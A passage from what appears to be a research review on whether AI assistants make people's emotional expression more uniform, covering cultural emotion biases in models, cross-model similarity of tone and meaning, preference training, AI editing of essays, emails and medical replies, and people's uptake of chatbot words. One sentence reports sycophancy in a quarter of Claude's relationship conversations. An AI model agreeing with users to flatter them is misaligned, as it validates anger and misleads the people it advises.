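The excess comes mostly from pleasant feelings. Every model put friendly feelings and closeness further above guilt and shame than people did, and five of the six resembled people in rating anger and frustration above guilt and shame. The bias is therefore a tilt toward friendliness more than a general preference for emotions that tie people together. (One table in the paper labels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which contradicts the paper's own definitions. This is probably a slip in the table alone, because the researchers' reanalysis of the human data reproduced the original findings.)

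The error about European Americans is surprising, since so much training text comes from the United States. Earlier benchmarks, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues review, mostly tested how models interpret emotion. CULEMO, for example, compares models' predictions with the emotion labels that people in different cultures give. In that work, models tended to match Western interpretations best. Evidently, a model that is good at labeling what an American feels can still misjudge how strongly Americans show it.

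The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The effective number of rating points used is the exponential of the answers' entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of answers at each point. An even split between two points gives exactly 2, while an 80/20 split gives about 1.65. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.79, compared with 4.94 among the Americans in the survey. The models reached 3.3 for the Mexican persona and 3.23 for the Chilean one, compared with 5.26 among people in each country. Phi and Qwen were exceptions when they rated friendly feelings for the Latin American personas, where they matched or exceeded the human spread.

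This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The 198 Americans in the survey differed in age, temperament and upbringing, whereas the model answered 190 times from a prompt that described one white American with none of these details. A model given 198 different biographies might well produce more varied ratings. Still, people who ask an assistant for help with a message often don't describe themselves either. If the retired teacher in Osaka types only that her cousin made a hurtful joke and she wants to reply, the assistant has little information to distinguish her from the student in Minneapolis.

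The models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Their ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another on average and at 0.47 with the human ratings. Some of each correlation reflects patterns nearly everyone shares, such as expressing positive emotions more strongly than negative ones, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either alone. The researchers found no meaningful difference between models from different countries, or between models that reason at length before answering and models that don't.

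Three further tests changed how the researchers questioned the models. The first raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Answers from Gemini, Phi and Mistral hardly changed, and DeepSeek's spread slightly more for the Latin American personas. Qwen had used between one and two effective points for the American persona. The higher temperature added about 3.4, but these more varied answers matched the human patterns worse than before. The GPT model accepts only its default temperature, so the researchers could not run this test on it.

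In the second test, the researchers asked about Mexicans and Chileans in English instead of Spanish, and all six models came closer to the human results. The models seem to have more usable information about Latin American habits in English than in Spanish. If assistants behave similarly in conversation, someone in Santiago who writes in Spanish could get advice that fits local manners less well than someone who asks about Chileans in English.

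The third test, which required a choice between two options, showed that a model's answer about a culture depends heavily on how the question is phrased. When the models had to pick which of two emotions the white American would express more strongly, five still chose the engaging one more often than not. But GPT and DeepSeek did so only about 55% of the time, and Mistral 57%, a much weaker preference than in the ratings. When the models had to pick the more expressive of two people, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT now chose the Latin American in 74% to 86% of cases, in line with the human survey. Mistral and Qwen, the only two whose ratings had agreed with the survey on this, now chose the American in 86% and 98% of cases.

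The survey is better evidence of models' assumptions about people than of how assistants talk, because users don't normally ask an assistant to imagine being from a country such as Chile and rate its own shame. These assumptions could still matter when an assistant drafts an apology or advises someone on how angry to sound. The six models are also older than the ones most people now use, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that newer versions may answer differently.

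### Emotional tone in ordinary replies

To see an assistant's default style, researchers have to give it an ordinary request and no persona. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, comparing at least 30 replies from each of 18 models to each of 279 English prompts. The prompts included requests for a joke, an opinion on whether testing video games is a good job, and a note asking a sister if the writer could borrow her slime. The researchers had removed instructions about style, such as a request to write like Hemingway.

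They compared the replies on 25 measures, two of which concern emotion. Both rely on a classifier that gives a text a probability for each of 28 emotion categories, one of them neutral. The emotion profile is the distribution of those probabilities across the categories. Emotion intensity is the highest probability for any category other than neutral. The name "emotion intensity" is slightly misleading, because the classifier can give joy a high probability even when the text expresses only mild joy.

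For each measure, the researchers calculated the average distance between two replies to the same prompt from one model, between two replies to the same prompt from different models, and between two replies drawn at random from all prompts and models. They combined these distances into a normalized similarity score, N:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

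N is 1 if replies from different models are as close as repeated replies from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For the emotion profile, N is (0.325 − 0.115) / (0.325 − 0.062), or about 0.80. This is the third highest of the 25 scores, and emotion intensity ranks fifth. The table shows both, along with the highest-scoring measure, similarity of overall meaning, and the two lowest-scoring measures.

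| Measure | Distance within a model | Distance between models | Random distance | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Emotion profile | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Emotion intensity | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.267 | 0.748 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

A score of 0.80 means that switching to a different model changes the emotional tone by about a fifth of the distance between repeating the same model and picking a random reply to a random prompt. That is a fairly small change, but it looks even smaller because the random pairs differ in topic. One pairs a joke with an explanation of assembly language, and any writer would sound more cheerful in the joke. A high N therefore mainly means that the models adjust their tone to the topic in similar ways, as people may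 do too. The models look less alike in the raw distances, where replies from two models were nearly twice as far apart in emotional profile as two replies from the same model. Qiu and colleagues collected no human replies, so their result supports the claim that models are alike in tone but doesn't show whether their emotional range is narrower than people's.

The two measures with the lowest scores are evidence against a single shared style. They record whether a reply starts with a courtesy such as "That's a great question" and whether it ends with one such as "I hope this helps." Each model tends to be consistent in these habits, but models differ from each other almost as much as random replies do. These phrases exist mainly to sound friendly, so they are part of an assistant's default emotional style even though they may barely affect the classifier's results. A user who switches assistants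 could easily notice the different courtesies while getting much the same advice.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of openly downloadable models from 2024 to 2026. Most measures changed significantly. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where the distance within a model changed, so newer models repeat themselves more. The distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed, including by 85% for stock openings and 169% for stock closings. These counts cover all kinds of measures, from vocabulary to the use of lists, and are not specific to emotion.

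If emotional style followed the same pattern, drafts would become more alike among people who use the same assistant and more distinct between people who use different ones. Two cousins could then sound less alike because one uses ChatGPT and the other Gemini. But the study is weak evidence about those products, because the researchers kept costs down by testing small models, including the cheaper ones that OpenAI and Google sell. The large models behind the main assistants may behave differently.

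None of this work was designed to examine replies to someone who is upset, where a default emotional style would matter most. An assistant can validate the person's feeling, suggest a kinder interpretation, give advice or recommend other help, and two assistants with the same overall warmth could differ in how often they do each. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships, which is relevant because agreeing with an angry user validates the anger. But this finding covers only one company's assistant, and without a comparable rate for friends or counselors, it can't show that Claude agrees more than people do.

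### Whether assistants are converging

Many researchers measure likeness by meaning instead of tone. They use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 real questions and requests with no single right answer, chose 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, similarity averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When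 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked whether this likeness is increasing. They compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured how far apart the answers from different providers were. On a classic creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 prompts from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 repetitions with different models standing in for each provider. However, the study took one answer per prompt from each model and did not control for answer length. If newer models tend to write longer answers, that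 alone could affect the similarity scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such scores need a better comparison. A score of 0.8 looks extraordinary beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues noted for random pairs of answers, partly because random pairs usually answer different questions. Two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a language and usually a rough length, all of which raise the score.

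Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the models in the original study and identified different ideas either by grouping the embeddings or by having a language model label each answer's central idea. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the share this stricter comparison would predict, so models do repeat ideas, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

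A second statistic has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would appear if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

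The same uncertainty applies to the metaphors about time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% in the original researchers' data. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models might be reflecting a common human habit. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from online workers, but they dropped the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

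The two sides have moved closer on some points. In what appears to be a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind is real, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

Qiu and colleagues add that embeddings capture only part of what makes two texts alike. They asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning, while a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. The two methods also give opposite trends. From 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with the decline that Patel and colleagues found, while the sentence-by-sentence distance grew by almost 10%.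 Newer models' answers are apparently more alike in gist but less alike in the specific points they make.

Embeddings are a poor guide to emotional tone. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the embedding similarity of two answers correlated at only 0.32 with the similarity of their emotion profiles. A furious note to the cousin and a gentle one could get a high similarity score because both would mention the wedding, the joke and the divorce. So the falling distances in Patel and colleagues' study are not evidence that assistants have become more alike in emotional tone.

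But the gist of an answer may matter more for emotion norms than its tone. Suppose one assistant writes a breezy draft to the cousin and another a solemn one, but both have the user name the hurt, assume good intentions and offer to talk. The drafts would differ in tone but handle the injured feeling in the same way, and how to handle a feeling is what a norm governs. Embeddings are reasonably suited to detecting this similarity, provided researchers compare the drafts with human replies to the same situation, not to unrelated ones. Making this comparison in conversations about feelings would test the second premise much more directly than metaphors about time can.

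### How training shapes the style

Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence on when models become alike. They used two openly available models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after every stage of post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

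The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after the first stage of training, 0.172 after preference optimization, and 0.164 after the last stage. Most of the convergence in meaning after the first stage therefore came from learning which answers are preferred. Habits such as stock openings and closings, however, became distinctive when the models imitated examples, and these differences grew in the later stages even as the answers became closer in meaning.

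The comparison covers only two models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared training material may explain part of the convergence. It also used the general prompts from the main study, so the result is only indirect evidence about emotional style.

Jiang and colleagues' study suggests why training on people's preferences might narrow a model's answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then use its scores to adjust the assistant. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with scores from six reward models. The scores tracked the average human rating less well among answers that people rated about equally, and among those they disagreed about.

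Suppose half the raters prefer a draft that tells the cousin off and half prefer one that lets the joke pass, so the two drafts have the same average rating. If the reward model still scores the forgiving draft slightly higher, training will push the assistant toward forgiveness with every user, including those who would have chosen the other draft. An arbitrary difference in one reward model's scores could become the default for millions of people.

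Part of the drop follows from how correlation works. Any imperfect measure does worse at ranking things that are nearly equal, just as a crude ruler can separate adults from toddlers but not two brothers of almost the same height. The drop therefore doesn't prove that reward models are especially bad at handling disagreement, but the mechanism doesn't require them to be. It works whenever a reward model gives different scores to answers that people value equally and training follows those scores.

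Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may also explain the tilt toward friendliness. People who rate answers tend to reward pleasant, agreeable ones, and a model that has learned to be pleasant might attribute the same warmth to anyone it imitates. They also suggest that the models confuse the emotions European Americans consider desirable with the ones they express. A European American may think it good to be close to others and still show more pride than closeness after passing an exam. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers could give the survey to the same model before and after preference training and check whether the tilt appears only afterward.

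Training does not fix the style completely. A company can attach standing instructions to every conversation in its app, or rewrite a user's request before the model receives it, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that neither step requires anything from the user. In their experiments, even small changes to the wording of a request for a metaphor made the answers more varied by most of their measures. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, without the instructions a company adds in its own app. The emotional style they measure may therefore differ from the one people meet in the ChatGPT or Gemini app, and a company can change that style overnight without retraining the model.

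## What happens to emotion when an assistant writes or edits a message

The third premise is that the default style enters the messages people send. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model something a person wrote, ask for a better version, and compare the two. Several of these experiments measure emotion, usually by counting words. The texts are mostly essays, stories, speeches, work emails and doctors' replies. Few experiments use private messages, which are harder to collect.

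### Editing adds emotional words

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI models and university students revised the same 86 essays. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student then revised their own essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

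The researchers looked up the essays' words in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions, such as joy, fear and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. When students revised their own essays, the share of words in any one category usually changed by less than 5%. When models made a general revision, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. At those rates, an essay with ten positive words would have about 14 or 15 after revision if its length stayed the same.

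The essays also became less personal. When the researchers asked for general revisions, pronouns fell by 40% to 60% and adjectives rose by 57% to 90%. Pronouns still fell by 31% to 56% when they asked for only minimal edits. In a message to the cousin, "You embarrassed me" might similarly become "The comment was deeply hurtful," which has a stronger emotional word but no longer mentions either person.

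This pattern is milder in stories about people's own lives. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. When the prompt asked the models to improve a story while preserving its meaning, emotion words rose by 14% on average, first-person pronouns fell by 9%, and contractions fell by 31%. The rise in emotion words may be smaller because personal stories start with more emotion than essays about cars.

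Some of the researchers who described the feedback loop between models and users have also tested rewriting. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) covers more than 880,000 texts, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. In the original speeches, emotional and evaluative words made up 4.6% of men's words and 4.8% of women's. After three models rephrased the speeches, the figures rose to between 5.6% and 6.1%. Words for negative emotions stayed close to 0.3%, so the increase came from other words in this broad category. Correcting only grammar and syntax produced smaller increases.

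One result in *CLEAR* (2025) appears to conflict with these. When Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments, their average polarity, the balance of positive over negative sentiment, fell from about 0.13 to 0.11, and the researchers concluded that the model tends to make texts more neutral. But polarity doesn't measure how much emotional language a text contains. If a text goes from four positive words and two negative ones to six and three, it has 50% more emotional words but the same balance.

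### What word counts miss

All of these figures measure vocabulary, which is a poor guide to what anyone felt. Lexicon-based methods usually score words one at a time, so they count "happy" as positive in "I'm not happy about what you said." They also can't detect sarcasm, and they count words that come with the topic as signs of emotion. An essay about self-driving cars needs words like "accident" and "safety" whether or not its author is upset.

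A lexicon can also miss feelings that people express through rhythm or omission. In one of van Nuenen's stories, a narrator describes a breakup in a breathless run of clauses that ends with "I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 separated the clauses into tidy sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying." The emotional word is still "crying," but the new version sounds more composed. The Osaka teacher's note to her cousin is an even harder case because it contains only thanks. A lexicon would score it as friendly, although she expresses her displeasure by not mentioning the joke.

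Even in unedited writing, emotional words are only weakly linked to the writer's personality. Sourati and colleagues analyzed essays by 2,348 students who wrote down whatever came to mind and then took a personality test. Use of negative-emotion words correlated at 0.19 with neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood. Squaring that correlation shows that the words accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the trait. A trait isn't the same as a feeling at the moment of writing, but the result suggests that counting emotional words leaves out a lot about the writer.

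Classifiers that judge whole texts can take context into account, but they make mistakes of their own. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate the sentiment of medical answers. The classifier labeled 82% of Claude's answers to one set of questions "very negative." The researchers attribute this to the classifier's sensitivity to cautious language, because Claude often hedged when it lacked clinical details.

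The lexicon studies therefore establish that editing changes emotional vocabulary, but not that the recipient will sense more emotion. Van Nuenen calls such measures proxies and notes that it's unclear which changes human readers notice.

### More emotional words, but less variety

A rise in emotional words isn't homogenization by itself. The evidence that edited texts become more alike comes mostly from other aspects of style.

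Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. They then scored the complexity of each text using four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21% to 50% across datasets and models, with the largest reduction when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. There were exceptions. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23%.

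A separate part of the study tracked what people posted from 2018 until late 2023 or 2024. The variance of complexity fell after ChatGPT's release among Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts, although it had already been falling among the abstracts. The estimated share of machine-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit link is fragile because the model used up to 20 months of past values, and only about two years of the data came after ChatGPT's release. Unlike the rewriting experiment, a time series can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who was posting. Neither the experiment nor the time series measured whether emotion became less varied.

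The study does have something to say about emotional words as clues to the writer. The researchers trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy score fell by about 0.06. Some emotional clues disappeared and others remained:

- Negative-emotion words no longer had a statistically significant link to extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. Their link to neuroticism survived.
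- Positive-emotion words remained linked to extraversion and agreeableness.
- In the original speeches to Congress, women used slightly more negative-emotion words than men. This difference largely disappeared after rephrasing.

Some correlations lost statistical significance after only tiny changes. The correlation between pronoun use and extraversion, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

Van Nuenen's stories show that a text can gain emotional words while its style becomes more uniform. Besides counting emotion words, van Nuenen compared the variance of 58 style features before and after rewriting. Claude reduced the variance of 78% of them, Gemini 74% and GPT-5.4 60%. Texts can become more alike by changing in opposite ways. For example, contractions became rarer in transcribed speech and slightly more common in recollections that were already formal.

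The two findings are compatible. Suppose three messages contain zero, two and seven emotional words, and an assistant edits them to contain four, five and six. The average rises from three to five, while the gap between the least and most emotional messages shrinks from seven words to two.

It is less clear whether people's use of emotional words becomes more alike. Van Nuenen's percentages cover all 58 features together, so the features that narrowed may not include emotion words. For one model, Gemini, the speeches to Congress suggest the opposite of narrowing. The differences and confidence intervals that Sourati and colleagues report imply that, among speakers of the same sex, the standard deviation in the share of emotional and evaluative words rose from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points after Gemini rephrased the speeches. Part of that rise could be noise, since rephrasing often shortens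 texts and percentages vary more by chance in shorter ones, but it is still a reason not to assume that a general narrowing of style extends to emotional vocabulary.

### Warm, formal emails and caring doctors

Work emails provide better evidence that emotional tone itself becomes more uniform. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer at a fictional company. In one scenario, a valued new employee asks for a private office, and the player has to refuse by email without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the employee and decides whether the email succeeded.

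The researchers collected more than 600 emails written by people and models. Gemini 3 Flash scored them from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how much the writer tried to understand and help the recipient. Human annotators broadly agreed with its scores. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails were much more varied, and some were curt or openly annoyed. When models rewrote the human emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic, and those that had been least so changed the most.

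That last detail matters because it distinguishes convergence from a general rise in warmth. Suppose each email starts with an empathy score of x and an assistant moves it a fraction k of the way toward a target t. Its new score is:

x + k(t − x)

If editing moves each email's tone score a fraction k of the way toward a target, the distance between any two scores is multiplied by 1 − k, and their variance by (1 − k)². With a target of 6 and k = 0.5, emails that score 2 and 6 end up at 4 and 6, and the variance falls to a quarter. Measurement error could explain some of the pattern, since an email that gets an unusually low score by chance will tend to score higher the next time. Still, we would expect this pattern if editing made tone more uniform.

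Players also had a reason to accept the change. People's own emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models, and human emails that a model had rewritten often did better than those written by a person or a model alone. But GPT-4o judged which emails succeeded. Other models sometimes judged them differently, and a real employee might too. The game may also have encouraged rude emails, because some players grew annoyed after failing repeatedly.

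People sometimes want to sound cold. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a customer who has to word a complaint strongly before a bureaucratic company will notice it. When they asked a small Qwen model to rewrite emails with as little empathy and formality as possible, it failed unless they supplied human examples. They also measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has at each step as it predicts a text. Perplexity was about 2.5 for the model's own attempts at cold, casual emails and 39 for similar emails written by people. The bus driver might have trouble getting such a model to sound as angry as he is.

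Models also tend to make medical replies warmer. Barone and colleagues had models rewrite about 50 explanations from US government health websites and about 50 doctors' answers from an online consultation service, then used a classifier to identify the main emotion in each text. The table shows the results for Mixtral, an older open model that produced some of the largest changes.

| Type of reply | Most common emotion in the originals | Most common emotion after rewriting |
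|---|---|---|
| Health website explanations | Approval, 78.4% | Caring, 76.5% |
| Online consultations | Caring, 33.3% | Caring, 92% |

The consultation answers became much less varied when rewritten. Two of the doctors' answers picked at random had about a 56% chance (0.333² + 0.667²) of matching on whether caring was the main emotion, compared with about 85% for two rewritten answers. The website explanations changed just as much, but mostly from one dominant tone to another, so they stayed fairly uniform.

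Part of the increase came from the prompt, which included an instruction to enhance the emotional tone of the replies as well as their clarity. But when GPT-5 answered the consultation questions from scratch, without a request for empathy, caring was again the main emotion in 92% of its answers. Disapproval, which was the main emotion in 7.8% of the website explanations, became rarer or disappeared in most of the models' versions. Patients in the study, who read the replies one at a time, preferred the rewritten ones for their clarity and emotional tone.

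One finding by Sourati and colleagues seems to contradict this warmth. Their classifiers more often labeled writers as *low* in empathy once the text had been rewritten. But those classifiers predicted how writers had described themselves on a questionnaire, based on wording habits learned from unedited texts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues scored how considerate an email was toward its recipient. A rewritten message can be more considerate and still lose the wording habits that mark its writer as empathetic.

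### Suggestions, drafts and cultural style

Even before ChatGPT, studies found that software could change the tone of people's writing. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos on predictive text, which suggests the next words as someone types. People wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the suggestions leaned positive than when they leaned negative. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hohenstein and colleagues, which found that people's messages became more positive when they used smart replies, the short ready-made answers in messaging apps. These tools offered only a few words at a time, and people could ignore them by continuing to type.

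Later experiments tested whether suggestions also bring a particular culture's manners into people's writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. GPT-4o often suggested text that suited an American writer, such as pizza for the favorite food and Christmas for the favorite festival.

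On average, suggestions supplied 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. The Indians who saw suggestions wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as if explaining them to a Western outsider. This is evidence about cultural style rather than emotion, and only the email was addressed to anyone. But it shows that people can adopt another group's way of writing through suggestions of a few words at a time, even on subjects they know well.

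The closest thing to a follow-up on emotional manners is *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, published in September 2026. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could call up a draft, direct for one email and indirect for the other, and edit or ignore it. In the scenario about requesting leave for a friend's wedding, the direct draft said that missing it was "truly not an option," while the indirect draft contained at least four apologies.

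The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, including apologies, per 100 words. Without help, the Japanese participants used more of them than the Americans. When given a draft, both groups wrote in a style closer to it. The Japanese participants' writing changed most with the direct draft, and the Americans' changed most with the indirect one. Everyone wrote the unaided email first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison, but neither would easily explain why the two drafts changed the writing in opposite directions.

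If everyone keeps the same proportion of a draft, people whose own style is furthest from it will change the most, as in the formula above. The larger shift under a foreign style therefore doesn't have to mean that people are especially open to it. Giving everyone the same draft would also bring the two groups closer together for this reason. If each group received a draft in its own style, most of the difference between them could remain.

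This experiment shows that people follow drafts, but not that current assistants make Japanese emails more American. The researchers chose pairs of drafts that differed as much as possible. In their comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirect drafts for Japanese prompts than for English ones. If the teacher in Osaka wrote to her assistant in Japanese, she might get a draft closer to her own manners than the one the student in Minneapolis would get. An apology is also as much a social convention as a feeling, so a count of apologies is weak evidence of how guilty anyone felt or wanted to seem.

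### How much of the text people let the assistant write

The content of a message also depends on how people use the assistant. Besides analyzing the student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial in which 100 American adults wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

Of those 55, 28 used the model little to generate text. They asked it for information or criticism, or ignored it, and 12 refused to let it write any of the essay. Their essays resembled those of people who had written alone, and they felt just as strongly that the result was in their own voice. The other 27 relied heavily on the model. Their essays had about half as many pronouns as those of people writing alone and were 69% more likely to take no side on the question.

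The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it, so the trial doesn't prove that consulting an assistant is harmless. People with a strong opinion or a distinctive style may have been less willing to hand over the writing, in which case their essays would have stayed distinctive anyway. The student essays are better evidence about editing, because the models revised the work of every student, including those who might never have asked. Editing is also the more common kind of writing request to ChatGPT.

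The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. If people feel the same way about personal messages, they may send a note even when they notice it doesn't sound like them.

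## Whether people take on an assistant's emotional habits

The fourth premise is that people internalize an assistant's style and keep it when the assistant is absent. Using an assistant doesn't guarantee this, since someone could send machine-written apologies for a year and still apologize in person as before. For the retired teacher in Osaka, the test would be whether the note she writes herself after the next family quarrel resembles the assistant's. The strongest evidence on internalization is about single words. A few experiments come closer to emotion, but most last less than an hour, and the longer ones measure loneliness or well-being more often than how people express and manage their feelings.

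### A word picked up during a game

The clearest test is a guessing game described in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026). In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures and had to pick the one a chatbot was describing. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup," and chose that word at random for each participant. After each round, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

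Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures aloud for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. The 496 participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Each person had been randomly assigned the word their chatbot used, so an ordinary preference for "cup" can't explain the gap. The figures during the game were 61% and 17%, so the effect had weakened only a little after the puzzles. When asked which of the two words they preferred, participants picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people, or 3%, had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

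This is internalization, since the habit outlasted the conversation, but the experiment followed the habit for only a few minutes. The words were also easy to adopt, because "mug" and "cup" mean nearly the same thing and nobody minds which one a person says. A new way of handling a family quarrel carries more social risk.

People pick up words from human partners too, and Yakura and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect as comparable in size to that found in conversations between people. If assistants have an unusual influence on language, it may be because so many people talk to the same few of them.

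### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

Researchers have studied speech to find out whether something similar happens outside experiments, because people choose their own words in unplanned conversation, whereas ChatGPT may have written parts of an essay. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 abstracts from machine learning conferences with 1,000 talks. Words such as "significant" and "crucial" became more common in both, though the increase was smaller in the talks. But the speakers may have used a language model to prepare their talks or slides.

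Yakura and colleagues reduced this problem by studying podcasts. From about 1.4 million English episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, they kept 824,634 in which at least two people talked back and forth and a classifier judged the speech spontaneous. The classifier was trained on human ratings based on signs such as hesitations and corrections. To find out which words ChatGPT favors, they had several of its models edit human writing and checked which words appeared in more texts afterward, and "delve" ranked first.

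They then needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. For this they used a method called synthetic control:

1. They set aside the words closest in meaning to "delve," which ChatGPT might have affected too, and words that ChatGPT itself uses unusually often or rarely.
2. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had risen and fallen most like that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
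3. They combined these into a weighted average that matched "delve" as closely as possible before the release. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 1.
4. They followed this average after the release and treated it as the expected use of "delve" without ChatGPT.

As a check, they repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favored it. "Delve" departed from its comparison average more sharply than any other word did from its own, relative to how closely each average had fit before the release. A given word would rank first of 101 by chance about 1% of the time.

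The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the last six months of data.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

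The 44% rise is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The evidence for education is weaker, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common. Other words also became more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 rose in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date, they found no such rise.

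The researchers don't know which podcasters used ChatGPT, and a host could have picked up "delve" from a guest or a newspaper. Words that ChatGPT avoids also didn't become rarer, so speakers seem to have added some words without clearly giving up others. That is a change in average usage, and it doesn't show that speakers came to talk more alike.

### Why "delve" fell out of favor

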